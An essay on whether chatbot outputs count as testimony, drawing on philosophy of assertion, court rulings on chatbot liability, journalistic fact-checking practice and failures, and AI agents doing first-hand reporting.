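Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to a conversational partner's goals and act accordingly. If the partner wants to know when a train leaves, a respectful speaker tries to give a true and relevant answer. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a joint activity in which people expect one another to cooperate.

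Almotahari's main argument that models lack this respect is indirect. Benefiting from someone's cooperation without returning it is a kind of mooching, so people owe discursive respect to a partner who shows it to them. You owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are in mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still responding. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, and suggests that we owe it none because nobody can hurt it by making it feel small.

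This inference is the most doubtful part of the argument. An adult can show discursive respect to a small child without being entitled to any in return. Almotahari replies that the adult is acting as a caretaker, and that the child is exempt because it cannot do an equal share. Chatbot users can do an equal share, so they are not exempt. But Almotahari thereby concedes that what people owe each other in a conversation depends on more than the respect they receive. Perhaps we owe a chatbot nothing because it has no feelings to hurt, even if it takes proper account of our questions.

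The conclusion also applies only to "assertion" in Almotahari's technical sense, which is the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should. Almotahari allows that a sufficiently accurate model could pass on knowledge in some other way, and compares this to macaques' signals.

Elizabeth Fricker makes a similar concession. In a 2023 talk, *Real and Fake Testimony*, she argued that what Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT produce is fake testimony, because it mimics an intentional act of communication but is not one. She had earlier applied the label to automated train announcements. But Freiman (2024) reports in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that she held that discovering an announcement is automated does not undermine a passenger's basis for believing it.

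### Reputation, questions and roots

A blogger who writes as TsviBT raises more practical objections in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). TsviBT wants people who publish claims to stake some of their reputation on them, so that readers can keep track of who is reliable about what. Readers should also be able to ask the author for examples and definitions, and to ask what the author is unsure of.

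Finally, TsviBT wants readers to be able to trace claims back to the original testimony. Suppose David thinks people should shun Alice, because Carol says Alice is a liar and Bob says Alice is a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one source. TsviBT complains that model text consists of unsourced summaries of something like a consensus, which makes it hard to discover a shared source like Eve.

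Models meet some of these demands better than others. They can answer follow-up questions, and Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that advanced chatbots often defend their statements, explain them and retract them when shown to be wrong. But an explanation helps a reader only if it matches the real basis of the statement. Tracing a claim to its source does not require a mind. Software that recorded its sources could show that Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, while a person might have forgotten where they heard it. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, similarly wants machine outputs to rest on grounds that people can challenge, not on confidence alone.

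Reputation is harder to replace. Users can learn how accurate a model is, but the model may lose nothing by being wrong. TsviBT mainly criticises people who publish a model's text as their own, and says that the text would not be their testimony even if models had minds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a related reason for not wanting AI-written philosophy. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes him as saying that when an expert human wrote something, that is evidence that the view is "worth thinking about". Readers who mistake a model's text for an expert's will think they have this evidence when they don't.

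### The airport loudspeaker

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take the opposite view from Fricker on a nearly identical example. In a passage that Almotahari quotes, they imagine an airport employee making an announcement over a loudspeaker. If that is an assertion, they ask, why isn't the same announcement by a computer? The message has the same function, sounds the same to passengers, and gives them knowledge in the same way.

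Almotahari denies that the passengers get their knowledge in the same way, because the computer is not cooperating with them, but makes an exception for an employee who makes the announcement as a mindless task. Passengers would learn the gate number equally well from a bored employee and an attentive one, and most could not tell which they were hearing. So discursive respect does not seem to be what makes the announcement informative.

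In later work, Freiman proposes a separate category called AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge from a conversational AI in this way if four conditions hold:

- The output states a proposition, or the person can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
- The person experiences it much as they would experience testimony from a human.
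- The proposition is true.

A virtual assistant gives AI-testimony when it looks up the number of Covid vaccine doses given so far and puts it into a sentence, because no human thought of that sentence. A smartphone that reads out a text message from Freiman's brother does not, because the brother composed the message. Freiman assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system but does not settle how they should divide it.

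The definition separates AI outputs from recordings and relayed messages, but it is incomplete as an account of knowledge because none of its four conditions requires the system to be reliable. A chatbot that guessed a train's platform correctly would meet all four, and a passenger who believed it would be right only by luck. Requiring the output to seem human does not ensure reliability either, since a table of departures can be just as reliable as a friendly voice.

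Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for being able to assert. First, the speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their purpose is to be true or informative. Second, those who interact with the speaker must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training to be correct may allow it to meet that requirement, but it still fails the second.

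On this account, according to Williams and Bayne, a sanction requires that hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human ratings may make models sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. It responds to complaints, but nobody has punished it and it has not asserted anything.

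The comparison with a thermometer, which can be recalibrated but not sanctioned, is a good argument against calling chatbots asserters. But recalibration still helps the people who use the thermometer. Sanctions are useful to hearers mainly because they make speakers more accurate, and a machine may become more accurate without minding being corrected.

Williams and Bayne propose a category between asserting and not asserting, which they call proto-assertion. When a toddler answers "zoo!" to a question about the day, it is unclear whether the toddler has asserted anything, because toddlers have only some of the necessary abilities and have them imperfectly. Williams and Bayne apply the idea to chatbots, which have a different mixture of abilities. They cite experiments that found patterns in a model's internal activity that tracked whether statements were true. Changing those patterns made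 the model treat false statements as true, and vice versa, which suggests that it has something at least a little like beliefs. Proto-assertion allows an answer between yes and no, but it does not by itself give hearers anyone to hold responsible.

### Meaning and make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that chatbot outputs do not literally mean anything. On many theories, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate or follow social conventions, and chatbots do neither. On this view, users play a game of make-believe in which a fictional character answers their questions.

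Mallory uses this to reinterpret a well-known story about ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He took her request as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory suggests she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play.

People can still learn facts through make-believe. Mallory's example is a pocket calculator, which does not know any arithmetic or intend to tell anyone anything. Its users treat the marks on its screen as answers and gain knowledge because those marks reliably match the correct results. People can play the same sort of game with a Ouija board, but its answers do not depend on the facts.

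The claim that the outputs are meaningless is controversial. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that they have meanings and can be true or false. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot's linguistic abilities and a calculator's. Whether the outputs have meaning matters less for trust than it might seem, because a model may refer to things successfully and still produce a false statement about them, as Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*.

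### Does a reliable source have to assert?

In one of Jennifer Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher named Stella teaches the theory of evolution without believing it. In another, a head injury makes a woman named Bertha lie compulsively about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon who can't repair the damage secretly alters her brain so that she also misperceives animals, in a way that her lies correct. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, and she then lies by saying that she saw a deer. Her reports about animals are therefore nearly always right, even though her beliefs about them are nearly always wrong. Lackey argues that a neighbour can learn from Bertha that there is a deer on the hiking trail.

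If Lackey is right, even a speaker who is trying to deceive can pass on knowledge. This weakens any objection to chatbots that rests only on their lack of beliefs or sincerity. Lackey herself does not apply this argument to machines. Freiman quotes her as saying that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives.

The cases also don't answer part of the objection, because people can hold both women responsible. The school can discipline Stella if she teaches something false, and neighbours who learn about Bertha's lies can confront her. Neither case shows what happens when nobody is answerable for a statement.

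The case against machine testimony assumes that asserting requires someone who can answer for what they say, and that only an assertion can give a hearer a reason to believe. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is false, and Almotahari and Fricker do not hold it. A reliable source can give people reason to believe something without asserting it, as a bridge sensor does when it gives drivers good reason to change their estimate of whether the bridge is closed.

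However, a source that cannot assert leaves more work to the hearer. A driver who takes a friend's word can rely partly on the friend's willingness to take responsibility for it. A driver who relies on a sensor or a chatbot needs evidence of its accuracy, and most chatbot users have little evidence of how well the system answers their particular kind of question. Users also need someone with a reason to fix the system when it goes wrong. A person or company could meet both needs.

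### Who could answer for the output?

In proxy assertion, one party asserts something through another. Williams and Bayne describe an example from Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. The father is responsible for what she says on his behalf. Perhaps a company could assert things through a chatbot in the same way.

A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the father, since nobody decided on the particular sentence it produced. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel discuss a clearer case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses every fine the system issues.

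Butlin and Viebahn raise another difficulty. If the proxy only reads from a script, it is a conduit and the assertion belongs entirely to someone else. If it is free to interpret what its principal thinks, it seems to make its own assertions about the principal's views, so it needs the abilities that critics say chatbots lack. Williams and Bayne add that calling a chatbot a mere conduit understates what it can do.

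This matters for describing the chatbot accurately, but less for finding someone responsible. A shop can agree in advance to honour whatever price its till prints, however simple or sophisticated the till is. The police department likewise takes on responsibility by endorsing the system's fines, though it must know enough about the system to do so sensibly.

Sparrow and Flenady call this "vouching." The person who vouches should be qualified and usually needs some way to check that the machine is working properly. They need not understand how it works, since a long record of good results may be enough. If someone disputes the output, "the machine said so" is only an excuse. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against blaming people who never agreed to vouch for a machine or had no way to check it.

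The three main candidates can vouch for different things. The developer can test a model on thousands of questions and change the model, so it can vouch for an error rate, but it has not seen the answer a particular user receives. A deployer, such as a shop with a chatbot on its website, covers fewer subjects and can compare the answers with its own policies. A publisher, including anyone who posts a model's text online, can check the exact sentence before others read it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* reports that Ruyant (2026), who also treats chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe, grants that these outputs become emails, news or scientific prose when people adopt them as such.

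A private conversation with a general-purpose chatbot often has no separate deployer or publisher. That leaves the developer as the only candidate to stand behind the answers, and developers usually tell users to check them.

### Chatbot statements in court

Courts have to decide who is liable for what a chatbot says, even though philosophers don't agree on what assertion is. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But it linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

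The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits a deployer well, since the airline wrote the policy that its chatbot got wrong.

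In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon established that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's general warnings about errors and a message from ChatGPT during the conversation that it could not open the link. Walters had shown neither negligence nor the higher degree of fault that public figures must prove, and he had suffered no damage. On the assurance view, the warnings helped OpenAI because it had used them to tell users not to take the output as its word.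 But the ruling depended heavily on what Riehl knew, so it leaves open what would happen if a reader believed such a statement and repeated it.

The Hamburg Regional Court was less favourable to a developer in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI. The company's chatbot, Grok, had posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, which Campact denied. The court treated the post as a statement that xAI had made its own by publishing it on Grok's account. In this case, xAI was the publisher as well as the developer, and the post was public.

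In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the output. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech, and allowed product liability claims to proceed. The judge limited those claims to defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it, so they would not obviously help someone whose only complaint was that a chatbot had told them something false.

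## How does human reporting become reliable?

A company that takes responsibility for a chatbot's statements still has to get them right. Magazine publishers have a similar problem, because they are responsible for articles whose facts other people gathered. Some employ fact-checkers, who try to confirm everything in an article before publication. The New Yorker has the best-known fact-checking department, and Peter Canby, who ran it, described its methods in a 2002 lecture, *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*. The department checks the poems, cartoons and table of contents as well as the reporting.

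Few publications check facts this thoroughly. The journalism institute Poynter (2012) reported that Newsweek had dropped its checkers more than 15 years earlier and that a checking department had come to look like a luxury. Poynter later corrected the article, which had first said that Time had no dedicated checkers either.

### Checking one sentence

In one of Canby's examples, the novelist John le Carré wrote that his con man father ran for Parliament in 1950. Canby says only that a checker has to make sure it wasn't 1949 or 1951, but the sentence can illustrate the whole process.

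A fact-checker starts by marking each thing in a sentence that could be wrong. If the sentence says that someone's father was a con man who stood for Parliament in 1950, there are at least four: that he was a con man, that he stood for election, that the election was for Parliament, and that the year was 1950. Canby describes the work as taking the piece apart and putting it back together. The checker separates the claims because they need different evidence. For example, election results can settle the year but not whether a candidate was a con man.

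Next, the checker asks how the writer knows. If the writer relied on a document, the checker reads it too. For a John McPhee piece on geology, this means checking that McPhee read a geological survey's report correctly. Le Carré may have been relying on memory, and he could remember his father's campaign vividly but put it in the wrong year. So the checker looks for a record that does not depend on him. Britain held general elections in February 1950 and October 1951 but none in 1949, and the published lists of candidates would show which election his father stood in.

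The New Yorker began to insist on seeing writers' notes, tapes and transcripts after a libel case over Janet Malcolm's unflattering 1983 profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. Masson accused her of rearranging and even inventing quotations, and the case ended in Malcolm's favour in 1994. Canby warns that notes can be wrong too, because reporters cannot write as fast as people talk. People also often say the most important thing after the reporter has put the notebook away, so the reporter has to write it down from memory.

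For this reason checkers prefer to use the notes and also phone the people in the story. They go over the information in a quotation but never read the quotation aloud, because people who dislike how they sound may deny having said it. Osborne's *Just the facts, ma'am* describes how Sara Lippincott, who checked facts at the magazine for 16 years, tried to reach someone she was sure could confirm a small anecdote about the first large-scale nuclear reactor. The person was not at home, so minutes before press time she had the police track them down. She took such trouble because, as McPhee's *Draft No. 4* (2018) quotes her, a printed error will go on "deceiving researcher after researcher", each of whom makes new errors based on it.

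Checkers also seek the other side, especially when a statement could damage someone. Le Carré's father was dead by then and could not answer the accusation that he was a con man, so a checker would need court records or people who had dealt with him. Living subjects can answer for themselves. Before publishing Lawrence Wright's article on leaving Scientology, The New Yorker assigned five checkers and sent the Church of Scientology 971 queries, according to Poynter's *New Yorker sent Scientologists 971 fact-checking queries*. Wright and a team from the magazine then spent eight hours going over the facts with four of the church's lawyers and others. People facing criticism have the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes, though they also have a motive to deny things that are true. Canby compares the process to "a series of controlled explosions", since it is better for people to get angry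 before publication than afterwards.

If the candidate lists give 1951 and le Carré insists on 1950, the checker can look for a third record, and the editor can change the year, present it as le Carré's recollection, or cut it. Canby says this kind of work takes judgement and "is not a science". Checking also has to come after rewriting. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a Time checker asked the management consultant Peter Drucker what sort of dog he had. Drucker described his lame, half-blind beagle as a "hunting dog", the checker wrote this down, and the writer changed it to a "ferocious German Shepherd".

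The last step is to publicly correct the errors that earlier checks missed. Canby calls mistakes "inevitable and constant", and readers write in to point them out. The online text of his lecture ends with a notice that "world" had replaced "war" in the eighth paragraph and that this has been fixed. However, the sentence still appears to be wrong, because it is about Vietnam but now refers to "the world war".

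### Placing and dating a video

A checker who has only a video from a stranger's account may have no one to question about it. Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can get, such as posts, satellite images and public databases. OHCHR, the United Nations human rights office, points out that such material is particularly useful to investigators who cannot reach a crime scene in time.

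In February 2023 a train carrying chemicals came off the tracks in Ohio, and officials burned off the vinyl chloride from five of its cars. People then shared a video of an enormous purple cloud over a shopping centre, supposedly filmed nearby. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *NOT REAL NEWS* describes how a check disproved this:

1. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, led to a TikTok user who had first posted the video in November 2022.
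2. In a later video, the same user explained that she had filmed it herself in Portland, Oregon.
3. The clip showed a crosswalk and a Home Depot hardware store. A search for the location matched the view to a particular street beside a Portland shopping centre.

The first step alone refuted the claim, because the video was posted three months before the cloud it was said to show had formed. But an upload date gives only the latest possible time of filming. The second step was testimony, and the third checked that testimony against something the user couldn't control. A Home Depot alone would have been weak evidence, since there are thousands of them.

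The written standard for such work is OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), produced with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its six phases are online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis (Fortuna, 2025, *Berkeley Protocol*). Preservation comes before verification because posts disappear, and once a video is gone, nobody can repeat the check or challenge it.

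The protocol is meant for investigating war crimes and human rights violations, where the results may have to stand up in court. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that reporters need their own protocol, and that most handbooks teach tools when the real difficulty is the method. The Ohio case supports this, because software found the earlier post but a person had to see what the date implied.

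### Why a second source may add nothing

Reporters like to have two sources for a claim, and the reason can be worked out exactly. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports it, and a source has an 80% chance of reporting it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A report is then four times as likely if the claim is true.

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. One report multiplies those odds by 4, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13 (about 31%), so the claim is still more likely false than true.

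If a second source that is just as good and independent of the first also reports the claim, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 9, and the probability rises to 16/25, or 64%. Independence here means that, once the claim's truth or falsity is fixed, what the first source said does not change the second source's chance of reporting the claim.

If the second source merely copies the first, it repeats the claim whether the claim is true or false. Its report therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 31%, even after fifty more copies.

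Many real sources fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second source copies the first half the time and finds out for itself the other half:

P(both report, if true) = 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72

P(both report, if false) = 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

The joint ratio is 0.72 ÷ 0.12 = 6, well below 16, so the odds are 6 to 9 and the probability is 40%. The table shows the same results as counts for 1,000 claims, 100 of which are true.

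| Who reports the claim | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two independent sources | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| One source and a copy | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| One source and another that copies half the time | 72 | 108 | 40% |

An independent second source removes 144 of the 180 false claims, along with 16 true ones, because it sometimes doesn't report what the first source reported. If it checks a claim and does not back it up, this offsets the first source's report, and the probability that the claim is true falls back to 10%. A copy of the first source repeats all its claims, so it cannot flag any of them as doubtful.

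Sources can also share a mistake without copying each other. Two honest reporters may interview the same misinformed official, and AI models trained on much the same text may make the same errors. One source with very good access can be stronger evidence than two ordinary ones. If an official record is 20 times more likely to list something when it is true than when it is false, a listing alone raises the chance that it is true from 10% to 69%.

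A reader who counts sources needs to know where each one got its information, but newspapers often leave this unclear. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) discusses a German study by Barbara Baerns, which found that about 90% of the news that agencies sent out was correct. Newspapers reprinted the errors without correcting them, so a reader who found the same mistake in five papers might have thought that five sources had confirmed it.

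### What reporters check

Most journalists have no fact-checking department and verify their own work. In *Verification as a Strategic Ritual*, Shapiro, Brin and colleagues (2013) asked 28 Canadian journalists to reconstruct how they had checked a particular newspaper story. Half had recently won awards, and the researchers chose the other half semi-randomly.

Nearly all of the reporters asked people to spell their own names. They checked names, numbers and other concrete details more carefully than broader statements, which they often reported on one person's word. To check quotations, some recorded and transcribed every interview, while others returned to the tape only if they had trouble hearing or feared a libel suit. They usually accepted what people said about their own past, sometimes because there was no practical way to check it.

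Shapiro and colleagues call verification a "strategic ritual", a phrase the sociologist Gaye Tuchman had used of objectivity, meaning that it helps distinguish journalists from other professional communicators. The phrase sounds more dismissive than the findings warrant, because some of the journalists compared several sources or analysed original data, and a few brought indexed binders to their interviews. Shapiro later described verification to Hong (2013) as a "discipline of compromise", which seems closer to the findings. The researchers could not verify the journalists' accounts of their own work, as Poynter (2013) notes, so actual practice may be somewhat worse.

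The uneven checking makes some sense, because a misspelt name is easy to prevent and certain to annoy people, whereas a claim like "the minister ignored the warnings" might take weeks to establish. But the claim about the minister matters more to most readers, who cannot tell from the page that it was checked less.

When reporters cannot check a claim, they can examine what evidence the person making it has. In *Journalistic evidence*, Godler and Reich (2017) reconstructed the work behind 847 Israeli news items and concluded that reporters systematically use evidence about their sources' evidence. For instance, a reporter who cannot obtain a confidential budget might establish that the official describing it helped write it. In a later Israeli study, *Justifying the news*, Reich and Barnoy (2023) found that reporters used evidence beyond what sources told them in 42% of items. They did so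 more often when the facts were in dispute or the story was risky to publish. Extra checking is most useful in those cases, although undisputed claims can also be false.

Reporters can judge experts in a similar way. Godler, Reich and Miller (2020), in *Social epistemology as a new paradigm for journalism and media studies*, discuss two experts who disagreed about how often Israel's Iron Dome system intercepted rockets. Most journalists couldn't assess the physics, but they could have noticed that the expert who defended the official figures had long-standing ties to the industry that built the system, and that he never answered the other expert's point about impossible interception angles. They could also have asked other specialists, or looked at how much damage the rockets did. Most Israeli journalists did none of this, and Godler and colleagues fault them for it.

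The same article describes a more careful investigation. The Center for Investigative Reporting, in San Francisco, built a database of California schools in earthquake zones from several official sources. The names did not match across sources, and many were misspelled. The reporter checked the database against documents and interviews, and the team trusted it only once all three agreed.

### How often newspapers are wrong

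Researchers have measured newspaper accuracy since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley mailed articles to the people quoted in them and asked them to mark the errors. They found at least one error in 46% of the stories. Later American studies using roughly the same method found errors in between 41% and 61% of stories, according to a table that Stray reproduces from the journalism researcher Scott Maier.

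Maier ran the largest of these studies, in which people named in stories from 14 American newspapers found factual errors in 48% of the stories. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that the often-quoted figure of 61% also counts subjective errors, where a story is technically correct but misleading. Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in Switzerland and found factual errors in 60% of stories. The comparison between countries is uncertain because only half of the Swiss sources replied, and those who had spotted a mistake may have been more likely to do so.

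These numbers look worse than they are because they count stories, not statements. Slate reports that in part of Maier's data, sources found 2,615 errors in roughly 2,500 stories, or about one per story. If we assume each story made 30 checkable statements, about 3 or 4% of the statements were wrong. Most of the errors were also minor, such as a wrong age or job title. American sources rated factual errors an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

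People quoted in a story are imperfect judges of it. Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2006) suggests that the error rates may be somewhat exaggerated because the sources are too closely involved. Some may call a quotation wrong because they regret it, as Canby's checkers feared. But sources may also miss errors because they know only part of what a story covers, and an earlier study found them more lenient with reporters they knew personally. In Ireland, researchers fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found only 25 without an error. The sample is small, but the method does not depend on sources' opinions and gives a similar error rate.

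The newspapers' record on corrections is harder to excuse. Of the 1,220 stories in which the sources Maier surveyed found factual errors, they corrected 23, less than 2%. Many editors never heard about the mistakes, but 130 of the sources said they had asked for a correction, and only four got one.

### Rolling Stone, 2014

Ordinary checking is good at catching small errors, but it can miss much larger problems. In November 2014 Rolling Stone published "A Rape on Campus", by Sabrina Rubin Erdely. Its central account, of a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity, came from a student the magazine called Jackie. Within weeks the magazine had effectively retracted the account. After a four-month investigation, the local police said they had found no substantive basis for it.

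Rolling Stone asked Columbia Journalism School to find out what had gone wrong. The magazine gave the school Erdely's records and agreed to publish its report unedited, as *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation* explains. The report, Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone's investigation*, attributes the failure to the magazine's methods, not a lack of money or staff. Erdely had interviewed Jackie eight times, and a professional fact-checker had spent more than four hours on the phone with her. The checker said, "I did not have doubt," and found Jackie vivid and quick to correct details.

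Several other people seemed to support the account, but their information all came from Jackie. A university employee had told Erdely about the case and had mentioned it in testimony to the Senate, which gave Jackie what Erdely called a "stamp of credibility". A former suitemate confirmed that Jackie had told her about a gang rape four months after the alleged date. This showed that Jackie had not made up the story for the magazine, but it added little independent evidence of what happened at the fraternity.

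Erdely had better sources available in the three friends who Jackie said met her that night, but she never reached them. Jackie told her that one had refused to take part, and quoted his angry reply. He later said that the conversation never happened. All three would have denied the words Jackie attributed to them, and they remembered her describing her date that evening quite differently. Erdely said she would have switched to another case at once if she had known the conversation was invented. Steve Coll, one of the investigators, told Columbia Journalism Review that the most important failure was not finding the friends independently.

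Rolling Stone asked the fraternity for comment but gave so few details of the allegation that the fraternity could hardly investigate it, according to MPR News' *Rolling Stone rape story a failure of journalism* (2015). Asking the accused for comment only works if they are told what they are accused of doing.

Erdely and her editors said they had deferred too much to someone they believed to be a rape survivor. The report accepts that this influenced them, but points out that Jackie never asked them not to contact the friends. It also warns against treating the case as typical, citing research estimates that 2 to 8% of rape allegations are false. Even if an allegation is likely to be true before anyone checks it, the magazine was printing specific accusations about identifiable people, and each needed its own support.

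### Claas Relotius

Fact-checkers at the German news magazine Der Spiegel believed a journalist, much as the journalists at Rolling Stone had believed a source. In December 2018 Der Spiegel announced that Claas Relotius, a prize-winning young reporter, had been inventing material for years. Brigitte Fehrle, who served on the commission that investigated, says in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all of his texts proved to be incorrect or completely false.

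Der Spiegel had about 60 fact-checkers, according to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star*, and they went through every article. They could check a date or a place name against reference works, but they had only Relotius's word for what he saw in a remote town or what a stranger told him there. ayjay's *advice for der spiegel* quotes the magazine's explanation that this kind of reporting rested on editors' trust in their journalists. Lucas Graves, a researcher on fact-checking, told Bangor Daily News (2018) that fact-checking departments can find inaccuracies but are not designed to catch deliberate fabrication.

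That defence is only partly convincing. The commission found that the department had also missed ordinary errors that might have exposed him, according to the list of causes in Burks (2019), *Fakten versus literarische Qualität*. Someone who checks only small details can still catch a forger who gets many of them wrong, if they ask why there are so many errors.

Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter the magazine had paired with Relotius for a story about the Mexican border, caught him. Moreno doubted parts of the text, looked up its places and people on his own initiative, and found that the story was fiction. His editors did not believe him for several weeks. Relotius was their rising star, and they suspected Moreno of jealousy. Fehrle writes that the reporters' department saw checking one another's work as a sign of mistrust.

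Der Spiegel then required reporters to document their research more fully, and set up an office to follow up on readers' doubts. Fehrle thinks a similar fraud is now practically impossible if people follow the rules. She also mentions pessimists who say only that faking has become harder. They are probably closer to the truth, since a determined forger can invent notes as well as scenes. But if the notes give a real person's name and phone number, a checker can call that person instead of relying on the reporter.

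### Which features make the difference

No one seems to have put the same stories through different amounts of checking and counted the errors that remained. The evidence comes mainly from failures, where it is easier to see what was missing than to tell how much each step contributes.

Checking a story against the people and places it describes seems to be the most important feature of reliable reporting. Both magazines had professional checkers, but in both cases someone found the truth by reaching the people or places in the story. Checking an article only against the reporter's own material can show that it is consistent, but Relotius's prize-winning inventions were also consistent.

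Checks also have to be independent, and somebody has to act on a bad result. Moreno's check was independent and correct, but it had no effect until his editors took it seriously. Rolling Stone's editors failed to heed questions from their own fact-checker. An organisation that wants reliable reports therefore needs to give its checkers some power to delay publication, or at least require editors to explain in writing why they set a doubt aside.

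Penalties give people a reason to take this trouble. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Rolling Stone story ruined careers. The threat is much weaker for everyday errors, because the expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. In Maier's study, newspapers publicly admitted errors in fewer than one in fifty of the flawed stories. Porlezza and colleagues add that journalists who scrupulously correct their own mistakes may look worse than those who keep quiet. It would make more sense to punish people for hiding errors than for reporting them.

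A long list of corrections can be a sign that a newspaper is good at finding its mistakes. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributed the increase to the paper asking readers to report errors by email and on a free phone line, rather than to more carelessness. Corrections come too late for anyone who has already acted on a mistake, but they can stop other writers from repeating it.

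## Can AI systems find things out at first hand?

Some AI systems have found out things that nobody knew. Developers run these systems as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as web browsers and databases. Many people assume that AI systems cannot find things out, because they have never been anywhere and can only repeat what others have written. That was a fair description of chatbots that recalled everything from training, but it does not fit these agents.

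Original reporting means finding something out at first hand, by observation, interview, document or test, rather than from an existing account. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. The estimate does not measure how many of the facts an AI discovered, because a reporter may have done the interviews and asked a model to turn the notes into prose. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, list journalism among the roles that AI agents might take on in future.

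### The parts of a reporter's job

AI systems are probably worst at finding things out by being somewhere in person. A reporter in a flooded town might notice that the pumps are running only on the mayor's street, even if nobody asked them to check the pumps. An AI system can watch the town through a traffic camera only if someone has installed the camera, pointed it the right way and given the system access. Marchal and colleagues suggest that advances in robotics may connect agents to the physical world.

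Reading instruments is much easier. An agent that queries the bridge's sensor has about as good grounds for its report as a person looking at the same display.

Software can also ask people questions. In 2020 Google used Duplex, an automated calling system, to phone businesses and ask whether their opening hours had changed during the pandemic. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they used AI. These findings were first-hand because the systems got the answers from the people concerned. But the businesses wanted customers to know their hours, and the professionals had agreed to take part. A frightened witness is harder to interview and may talk only to a reporter they have come to trust. Still, some reporting fails because nobody contacts the right people. Rolling Stone's reporter never reached the three friends who would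 have contradicted Jackie's story, and an agent with their numbers could at least have called them.

A source who might lose a job over a story wants a promise that nobody will learn their name. Reporters have gone to jail rather than break such a promise. An AI system is poorly placed to make one, because the company running it usually stores the conversation, and a court can demand the records. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. A newspaper could run a model on its own computers and delete the recordings, but then the source would be relying on the newspaper's promise, not the AI system's.

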